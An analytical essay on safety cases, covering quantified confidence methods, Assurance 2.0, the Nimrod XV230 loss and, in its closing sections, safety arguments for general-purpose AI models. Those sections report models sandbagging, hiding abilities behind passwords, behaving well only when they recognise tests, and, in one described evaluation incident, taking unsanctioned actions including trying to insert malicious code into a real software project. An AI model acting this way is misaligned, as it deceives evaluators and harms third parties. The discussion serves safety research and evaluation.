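A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases. The assessor divides one unit of belief among "true", "false" and "don't know". Audun Jøsang draws the result as a point in a triangle, with belief, disbelief and uncertainty adding up to 1. Evenly balanced evidence is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and no evidence is (0, 0, 1).

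Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee proposed using this theory for safety arguments in 2013. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recalculated their example, which has the same structure as the argument about the shuttle. With its ratings, the shuttle's evidence would look like this:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
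|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the doors | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fault tree for the brakes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Brake tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The fault tree and the tests support the same claim, so Dempster's rule combines them. It multiplies the ratings, adds up the products that favour the claim, and rescales to leave out the cases in which the two items contradict each other:

belief = (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.815

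Two fairly good items of evidence have together produced a stronger belief than either gives alone, which is reasonable only if they are independent. Entering the same fault tree twice would raise belief from 0.70 to 0.90 without any new evidence. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence in safety arguments is often not independent.

The last step combines the results for the doors and the brakes. Ayoub and colleagues take the average, which gives a belief of 0.807 that both hazards are under control. This is higher than the belief of 0.800 for the doors alone, which makes no sense, since a claim about both hazards cannot be more credible than the same claim about one of them. Cyra and Górski instead multiply the beliefs when a claim needs all its premises. Without the scaling functions they fitted to people's judgements, this would give a belief of 0.65, a disbelief of 0.20 and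 an uncertainty of 0.15. An assessor could therefore report either 81% or 65% from the same ratings, depending on the rule.

### Twelve proposals and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence. Five used belief networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, and one used a weighted average. They first tried to reproduce each proposal's own worked example to check that they had understood it. Then they varied the example and looked for a result that no sensible assessor would accept. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that a defender could not easily blame the result on misuse.

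They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. They did not test the other three, because two came without an example to reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

One counterexample extends Ayoub and colleagues' argument from two hazards to 21. Proofs with the same rating as before cover the first 20, and a fault tree and tests cover the last. The calculated confidence that all the hazards are under control is as follows.

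| Situation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is as rated | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One proof turns out to rest on wrongly entered premises | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating records show that the last hazard occurs far too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues set no exact threshold, but they rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to its belief. All three arguments pass by that standard. The third has direct evidence that a dangerous state occurs much more often than the safety case allows, but belief falls by only about two percentage points because the average includes 20 good results.

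Multiplying avoids this problem but creates another. Graydon and Holloway applied Cyra and Górski's method to an argument with 20 hazards, in which the assessor was sure that four were under control, had "very high confidence" about 13 and "high confidence" about the other three. The result was "very low confidence" that the system was safe. The method gave the same grade when the assessor was sure about 19 hazards and had almost no evidence about the other. A certifier could not use it to distinguish an ordinary safety case from one with a serious gap.

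Another counterexample concerns the completeness of the hazard list. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng used a belief network to model the step from "hazards A and B have been eliminated" to "the system is safe". With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, their network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway changed the 85% to 99.9% and got 90.0%, then changed it to 0.1% and still got 86.4%. Such a small effect might be defensible if most overlooked hazards are minor, but that claim would itself need evidence. If the hospital shuttle's firm used this network, learning that the log had left out something like the ambulance entrance would hardly change the firm's confidence in safety.

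A third problem is that the number of hazards is partly arbitrary, because an analyst can describe the same dangerous states as one hazard or several. In the 21-hazard example with the faulty proof, suppose the analyst merges the 19 hazards with sound proofs into one. Belief then falls from 0.765 to 0.555, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed. Graydon and Holloway report a fall to 0.079 and conclude that the argument would become unacceptable, but they divided by 21 when only three hazards remained. With the correct figure, the argument would probably still pass. Their example is therefore weaker than they thought, but 21 percentage points is still far too large a fall to result from relabelling hazards.

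Only two of the twelve proposals had been tested empirically. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess simple arguments on a scale of verbal grades. The method's results typically differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 grades, about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. But Cyra and Górski had calibrated the method on the same answers, and even perfect agreement would not have shown that the students were right.

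In the other test, a survey, Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. This shows that most of the experts thought well of the method, but it doesn't show that the method works. One of the method's questions about a hazard log is whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled it. Graydon and Holloway point out that the answer would be yes even if the information showed that those people were incompetent.

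### Possible repairs

Giving serious hazards more weight would fix averaging only if the weights were so large that a single uncontrolled hazard defeated the whole argument, which would make the average act like an AND gate. None of the proposals explains how to choose the weights, and every published example with an argument over hazards uses equal ones.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could be accurate for most arguments even if it fails in extreme cases. They do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong either. A belief network with an AND gate would not hide a faulty proof, for instance. But someone would have to show that the method works on typical arguments, and they suggest three ways to do so:

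- Give several people the same argument and see whether they calculate similar confidence.
- Give the method different but acceptable arguments for the same system and see whether the results are similar.
- Check whether systems with higher calculated confidence later have fewer accidents.

The last test matters most, but it is the hardest to run because accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential. The amount of work is another obstacle. The network whose output barely changed when the hazard list was incomplete needs twelve variables and nine input probabilities for each step, and a full safety case may have thousands of steps.

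Some researchers avoid having to invent probabilities by counting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to report how many of the identified defeaters the engineers have resolved, such as 18 out of 20. This score has the same weakness as the number of hazards, because a team can improve it by splitting one easy doubt into five or by not looking hard for doubts.

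*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries language models as another source for the probabilities. The models replace the human experts in the Delphi method, in which participants revise their estimates after seeing one another's. The paper's main argument for this is that other people can reproduce the results. Reproducibility is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a method that always reports "medium" confidence is also perfectly repeatable, as Graydon and Holloway had already noted.

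### Assurance 2.0

The measure described earlier for the strength of a single item of evidence comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. For the whole argument, Assurance 2.0 uses logic to settle most questions before it uses any numbers.

In many safety cases, the subclaims only suggest that the claim above them is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to guarantee it wherever possible. In one of their examples, a test process is sound if the test oracle and procedure are sound and the engineers tested the actual software. This follows only if nothing else could spoil the tests, so they add a "side claim" that nothing else could, which needs its own evidence. While a system is in development, engineers can mark an incomplete step in the argument with a placeholder.

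In the shuttle's safety case, the assumption that the hazard log is complete would become a side claim. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim is unsupported if this side claim is unsupported, whereas in the belief network above, completeness added less than four percentage points of confidence.

The team then searches for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a run in which the shuttle's detector missed the dummy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as a photograph showing that the dummy stood in the shade. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Under this rule, 20 good proofs cannot make up for a faulty one, which prevents the masking that Graydon and Holloway found.

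The team can resolve a defeater by refuting it or by changing the system or the argument. It can also record any residual doubt and openly accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building a "countercase", a complete argument that the top claim is false. The safety case is finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

The team uses probabilities only after the argument has passed these checks. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them mainly for less critical systems and advise caution about absolute figures. The team can then use them to decide where more work would help most.

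### Where the judgement goes

This solves the masking problem but not the problem with the 20 premises. Assurance 2.0 still treats a premise as true once the evidence for it crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 99%, all 20 pass, and the top claim is then deduced as if it were certain, although the chance that every premise is true may be only 82%. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, because you can be almost sure that each ticket in a large lottery will lose without being sure that they all will.

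Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that small doubts about many items can add up, and expect the team to manage the combined risk as a residual doubt. But estimating that risk requires the calculation that their method was meant to make less important. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found no procedure in Assurance 2.0 for making the estimate.

In one of the paper's examples, the estimate may be impossible. Part of its cyberattack argument is that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. If the team doubts that it could detect an attack within a day, it has to estimate the risk of accepting that doubt. But the argument relies on detection because nobody can foresee what a new type of attack would look like.

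Assurance 2.0 still relies on human judgement, but in different places. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) acknowledge in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that people have to judge the evidence, the assumptions and the justification for each step. They also have to decide which doubts are credible and which are small enough to accept.

The new location is better, though, because a certifier can dispute the claim that a hazard log is complete and ask what supports it, but can say little about a weight of 0.05 in an average. The drawback is that the method helps less with comparisons. If two braking designs both have safety cases with no unresolved defeaters, a certifier still needs failure rates to tell which is safer.

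Recent trials mostly support using numbers sparingly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* concludes that credible figures are very hard to obtain, but that trying can improve the safety case. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case in 2026 likewise found the questions more useful than the grades. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look rigorous. It recommends that engineers record the reason for each defeater, how serious it could be and, if they dismissed it, why, so that a reviewer can check their reasoning.

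### Language models that look for defeaters

Searching for defeaters takes time and imagination, and several researchers have used language models to do it. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on language models and safety arguments, six of which proposed using the models to generate defeaters. They concluded that none of the studies showed that the models were effective.

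In one study, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about CERN's Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have reproduced their training data. They also note that some published "defeaters" are ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which a hazard analysis should find anyway. Finally, they ask whether a checklist of common defeaters would help engineers just as much, which would take little effort to test.

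Deciding what counts as a good defeater is also difficult. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two safety cases, for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had given each defeater three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it stated what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their scores for why the flaw mattered in the cruise control case matched 56% of the time, and about 57% would have matched by chance.

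Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to do the scoring and report an average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.84. This figure makes the classifier look much better than it is, because they tested it mostly on defeaters that had divided the reviewers and seem to have counted a match with either reviewer as correct. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, almost any answer would match. When the classifier was compared with each reviewer separately on what the flaw was and why it mattered, its agreement was close to chance in six of eight comparisons. It gave the top score 92% of the time, while the reviewers gave it 55% and 68% of the time.

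GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well write much better defeaters. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects that engineers, who for now must justify using AI in this work, will eventually have to justify not using it. But nobody can reliably score even a stronger model's defeaters if competent reviewers disagree about which ones are good. A more informative test would be to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many of them engineers find with and without a model's help.

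## Whether safety cases expose danger or hide it

Every method of combining evidence depends on someone looking for signs that the system is dangerous. The best-known safety case that missed such signs was for the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished the fleet's safety case the year before.

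Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the fire started in a compartment where fuel reached a hot-air duct. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and the next most likely source was a leaking pipe coupling. Three design decisions had created the danger. The manufacturers installed the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

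In the overflow scenario, every component worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* therefore states that it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said the cause would "never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel.

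### The fire hazard in the Nimrod safety case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority lists several false claims in the safety case about the compartment and the fuel system.

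| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts |
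| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had one a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak rate referred to all the couplings on an aircraft, 30 leaks a year would imply that more than 3,000 Nimrods were flying continuously. The discrepancy is smaller if the rate referred to each coupling separately, but the Authority still calls the figure far too optimistic. The safety case also missed the overflow, even though earlier flights had shown that a valve could expel fuel during refuelling, and that the fuel could run back along the fuselage and re-enter it through joints and seals.

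BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, Hazard H73, was both. According to Parallel Project Training, the company gave its customer the impression in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team then classified H73 as "tolerable". According to a news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the team's leader later told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable", and that it should have been graded higher.

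### Where the reasoning failed

Some of the argument's premises about the Nimrod were false. Anyone who had looked into the compartment could have seen that it had no fire suppression, and the crews could have said when the duct was hot. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the aircraft's home base helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

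The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This was a poor inference. After 30 years without such a fire, the formula for an observer with no useful prior knowledge gives a 14% chance of one in the next five years. The aircraft had also changed during that time, and counting only the 16 years since the refuelling modification raises the chance to 24%. These figures are crude, but they are far too high to justify treating the analysis as a formality.

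Another mistake was to infer from a long hazard log that the hazards were under control. The top claim should not have been accepted while H73 was open, because an open hazard is still unresolved. QinetiQ's signature could not make up for this, because its staff had not read the reports. They would presumably have signed whether the analysis was good or bad, so the signature had a Kemeny-Oppenheim measure of zero, meaning it gave no evidence that the analysis was good.

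Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. That seems likely, since fuel near a very hot pipe is a fairly obvious danger, but his conclusion assumes that the ministry would have acted on the finding. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which he said should have been a "wake up call", but the fleet kept flying.

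Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems and the project team substantially responsible and gave QinetiQ a share of the blame, but he also traced the causes to budget cuts and constant reorganisation. *The Nimrod Review* devotes a chapter to them, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safety. The warning was dismissed in the record of a meeting that year as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence". Haddon-Cave considered the cuts a significant causal factor, but their role is harder to test than that of the duct, because people who believed that the aircraft was safe anyway might have written a careless safety case even on a generous budget.

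### Leveson's objection

In a 2011 critique of safety cases, Nancy Leveson drew on the Nimrod and argued that asking developers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and neglect evidence against it. She proposed asking engineers to show how the system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis such as STPA. According to Hawkins, she also objects that developers often write the safety case after the design is finished, when problems are expensive to fix, and that they often treat it as a document to deliver.

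Confirmation bias can weaken evidence even if every reported result is true. Suppose a safe design passes each of ten independent tests with probability 0.95, and an unsafe design passes each with probability 0.5. If the engineers choose three tests in advance and the design passes all three, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is about 0.75. If they run all ten and report only three passes, the measure is about 0.03, because even an unsafe design has a 95% chance of passing at least three.

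Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that prescriptive rules have the same problem, since they imply that whoever follows them will be safe. He helped to build the British and Australian offshore regimes, and says that they rely on a strong regulator to challenge each case. He is right that a standard also contains a claim of safety, but a standard that fixes the tests in advance makes it harder to report only three of ten results. However, engineers can comply with it without looking for dangers that the committee that wrote it did not foresee.

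Peter Ladkin, who developed Why-Because Analysis, doubted that safety cases cause any special bias. In an email quoted by White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he wrote that assessors read arguments and supporting evidence under either regime, and that some companies submit the same material for the same equipment to both. In decades of teaching logic, he had not noticed confirmation bias systematically affecting people's ability to assess arguments once they had learned how. Hobbs (2015), however, writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown an untainted safety case to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Ladkin's reply mainly concerns assessors, but much of Leveson's objection concerns developers, who decide what the assessors will see.

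An inquiry into a rail accident at Waterfall, Australia, recommended an emergency door release for passenger trains. White describes setting out to argue in a safety case that the device made a train safer, but the evidence showed that it increased the overall risk and that removing or disabling it would be better. This example shows that an honest engineer can start with a claim and end up rejecting it, though it can't establish how often this happens.

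### Building the search for danger into the case

Hawkins proposes a method that makes this less dependent on the engineer's character. After each level of the argument, the developers look for reasons why the claims might be false or the reasoning might not hold. They must deal with these challenges before they break the claims down further. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the developers revisit it when the system or its use changes.

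His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Someone looking for challenges at this level might ask about electric shock. On the Nimrod, the same step would have required someone to look for evidence against the claim that couplings rarely leak, and the maintenance records contained plenty. The method is sensible, but the insulin pump example only illustrates it. A test would compare the dangers that teams find with and without the method.

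Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In 2017, he still called safety cases invaluable. The ministry has not adopted the new name, and the Military Aviation Authority still defines a safety case as an argument that a system "is safe". Even after his review, the Authority's manual reports that military safety cases are too often stores of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim.

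### Confidence without discovery

Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that raises people's confidence without being able to reveal a problem. QinetiQ's sign-off is an example. The fault lies in the activity, so it can affect open-minded people too. An auditor who sincerely wants to find hazards will still miss them if the audit checks only that each log entry has a signature.

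Such audits were a known problem before the Nimrod safety case was complete. Haddon-Cave recounts that a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove, London, that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

A blind activity can do more harm than wasting money. If people believe a compartment has a fire suppression system, they have less reason to worry about a fire there. Such an activity is hard to recognise from its results, because a good inspection of a good system also finds nothing. The hospital shuttle's firm could test its auditors by adding a false entry to a copy of the hazard log, such as a sensor the shuttle does not have, and seeing whether they notice.

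### Fallacies and practitioners' opinions

The Nimrod is one case, chosen because it ended in disaster. In a 2006 paper, William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases that had not been chosen because of an accident, two for European air traffic management and one for a proposed Swiss nuclear waste store. They found several kinds of fallacy, including omitted evidence and conclusions that did not follow from the reasons given. They used these findings, together with general lists of fallacies, to write a guide for reviewers.

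Several of the fallacies in the guide fit the Nimrod safety case, which, for instance, took no account of available counter-evidence about leaks. But three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are, and the study did not compare the reasoning in safety cases with the reasoning behind prescriptive standards.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, asked people who work with safety cases what they thought of them. They invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, among them two developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from an American federal agency. The participants then rated benefits and challenges from 1 to 5. Better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety each averaged 3.86, and usefulness for new kinds of system averaged 3.71. (These averages fit seven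 answers but not nine, so two people probably skipped the survey.)

The participants considered the difficulty of navigating large safety cases the most important of seven challenges. Manufacturers' freedom to overlook or omit dangers, which Cheng and colleagues connect with confirmation bias, came sixth. The participants were volunteers from personal contacts and conferences, and were probably more favourable to safety cases than most engineers. Even a large, representative survey would measure only opinions, and the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case might have rated it highly.

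### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

*Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) says that major accidents had kept happening in the North Sea oil industry but stopped after safety cases became compulsory. If such accidents had happened once a decade on average and the risk had not changed, the chance of none in the 29 years from 1992 to 2021 would be about 5.5%, so a clean record would suggest that the risk had fallen. It would not show why, because Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha also called for prescriptive rules, and operators had a strong reason to be more careful after the disaster.

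Leveson made the opposite claim, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data do not support her. But the data he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show what the regime changed. A comparison between industries would be confounded anyway, because governments tend to require safety cases where the work is already dangerous. Ordinary injury statistics do not help much either because, as Wilkinson notes, they do not track the risk of a major disaster.

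The best direct evidence concerns intermediate effects. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it has the same limitation as the interviews.

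Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work on safety cases, but in *Safety Cases* they conclude that the empirical evidence for the method's value is weak. They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the records required by DO-178C. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well each approach helped engineers understand and control the ways software contributes to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

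The second part would probably be inconclusive. If one approach led to ten events and another to five over the same amount of flying, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the second about 15% of the time even if the two were equally good. Companies are also unlikely to pay for doing the same safety work in several ways. Habli and colleagues therefore suggest setting out rival theories of how safety cases affect engineers' decisions, including theories unfavourable to safety cases, and observing real projects to see which fits best.

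An experiment could test Leveson's objection more directly. Researchers could give teams the same design, containing a known hidden hazard, and randomly assign some to show that it is safe and others to show how it could be unsafe. If 40% of the first group and 70% of the second found the hazard, about 40 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would measure how the instruction affects teams' chances of finding the hazard, but not how many accidents either instruction prevents.

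Prescriptive standards have no better evidence of this kind. The evidence from the fall in British boiler explosions was also a before-and-after comparison, and the excellent record of DO-178C could have several explanations besides the guideline. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established the effectiveness of most safety activities. The Nimrod is not evidence for the older approach either, because its design flaws had survived for between 13 and 33 years before the military required a safety case.

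Whether a safety case exposes danger or hides it may depend on the system. Habli and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for the wheel-braking software of a piloted airliner, but would reduce accidents and incidents for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Engineers understand wheel-braking software well and have decades of experience with it. For the taxiing software, writing the argument may be the first time anyone has to explain why the system should be safe.

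## Safety arguments for general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. They have no equivalent of DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so it is hard to say what a standard should require. A developer therefore can't cite compliance with a prescribed process as evidence that its model is safe.

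Some developers have borrowed the safety case because it lets them choose their evidence as long as they explain what it supports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy.

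The method was designed for systems with a known purpose. The shuttle's top claim covers one route, in daylight, at up to 25 km/h, but users decide what to use a general-purpose model for. Nobody knows what inputs the model will receive, so its test record cannot meet the condition that inputs have the same distribution in testing and in use. Some users will also deliberately search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

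There is no agreed list of hazards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers three main dangers, which the company chose itself: misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The part on misalignment includes the claim that the "threat modeling is sufficient". This claim, to which Anthropic gives about two pages, plays the same role as the assumption that the shuttle's hazard log is complete.

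### Arguing that a model cannot cause the harm

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by arguing that the model is unable to cause the harm. If a model cannot write a working computer virus, it doesn't matter how often users ask for one.

1. To cause the harm, the model would need a certain ability.
2. The model fails tests that it would pass if it had that ability.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm, whatever its users ask.

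In fault-tree terms, the first step holds only if the ability belongs to every minimal cut set for the harm. Suppose that a model cannot write a virus but can persuade an employee to reveal a password. Tests of virus-writing, however well designed, will not rule out a break-in at the company.

The second step usually relies on tasks that are easier than causing the harm, on the assumption that a model that fails them would also fail to cause the harm. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro took this approach.

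An inability argument also weakens as the product improves, because a better model may pass tests that its predecessor failed. A better brake, by contrast, strengthens the shuttle's safety case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic's argument was also meant to cover future models within a defined scope. That extension requires evidence that the later models still lack the relevant abilities, and such evidence is getting harder to find. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that its models score about as high as the tests allow. Saturated tests can no longer show that a model lacks an ability.

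### When testers fail to elicit an ability

Testers elicit an ability when they get a model to display it, for example by rewording the instructions, supplying software tools or training the model further on similar tasks. If they fail, that is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but the strength of this evidence depends on how good they are at eliciting abilities that a model has.

Let *h* be the claim that the model lacks the ability, and let *e* be the testers' failure to elicit it. If the model lacks the ability, they are certain to fail, so P(e|h) is 1. If they would overlook an existing ability with probability *m*, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is:

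(1 − m) / (1 + m)

If *m* is 5%, the measure is 0.90, which is strong evidence. If *m* is 50%, it is only 0.33. A hundred failed attempts may not provide much more evidence than one if they all used the same poor instructions. Testers may have a few weeks, whereas users have as long as the model is available and can use techniques invented after the tests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

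Researchers can estimate *m* by hiding an ability in a model and testing whether others can recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without using the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. However, an ability that a model learned to hide without researchers training it to do so could be harder to recover.

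Tests of what a model tends to do have a similar weakness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found no sabotage when it gave three Anthropic models AI safety research tasks. However, AISI noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch.

### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's argument about misalignment relies only partly on the models' limited capabilities. Three of its eight claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

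The claim about unknown misalignment rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic concludes from each line separately that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines are largely independent. But if models behave well only because they recognise tests, both the experience with earlier models and the tests of the current ones could be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists models' ability to recognise tests among the report's limitations.

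In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that it was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

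METR accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. The rating is weak evidence of safety if the same methods might have produced the same rating for a more dangerous model. If the risk is low because the models cannot do enough damage, a more capable model will need a different argument.

The review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR had more access for its work on automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for that risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

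METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty.

Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish enough for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions. She thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and that producing more evidence should come before checking structured safety cases. She is probably right about the priority, but writing out a safety argument can also show which evidence is missing, such as evidence that the threat modelling is sufficient.

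### Models that recognise tests

A general-purpose model can detect signs that it is being tested, and this can change its behaviour, whereas the shuttle's camera works the same way whether or not it is being tested. The model's good behaviour in a test may therefore have a cause that is absent in ordinary use.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that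 no real-world harm resulted.

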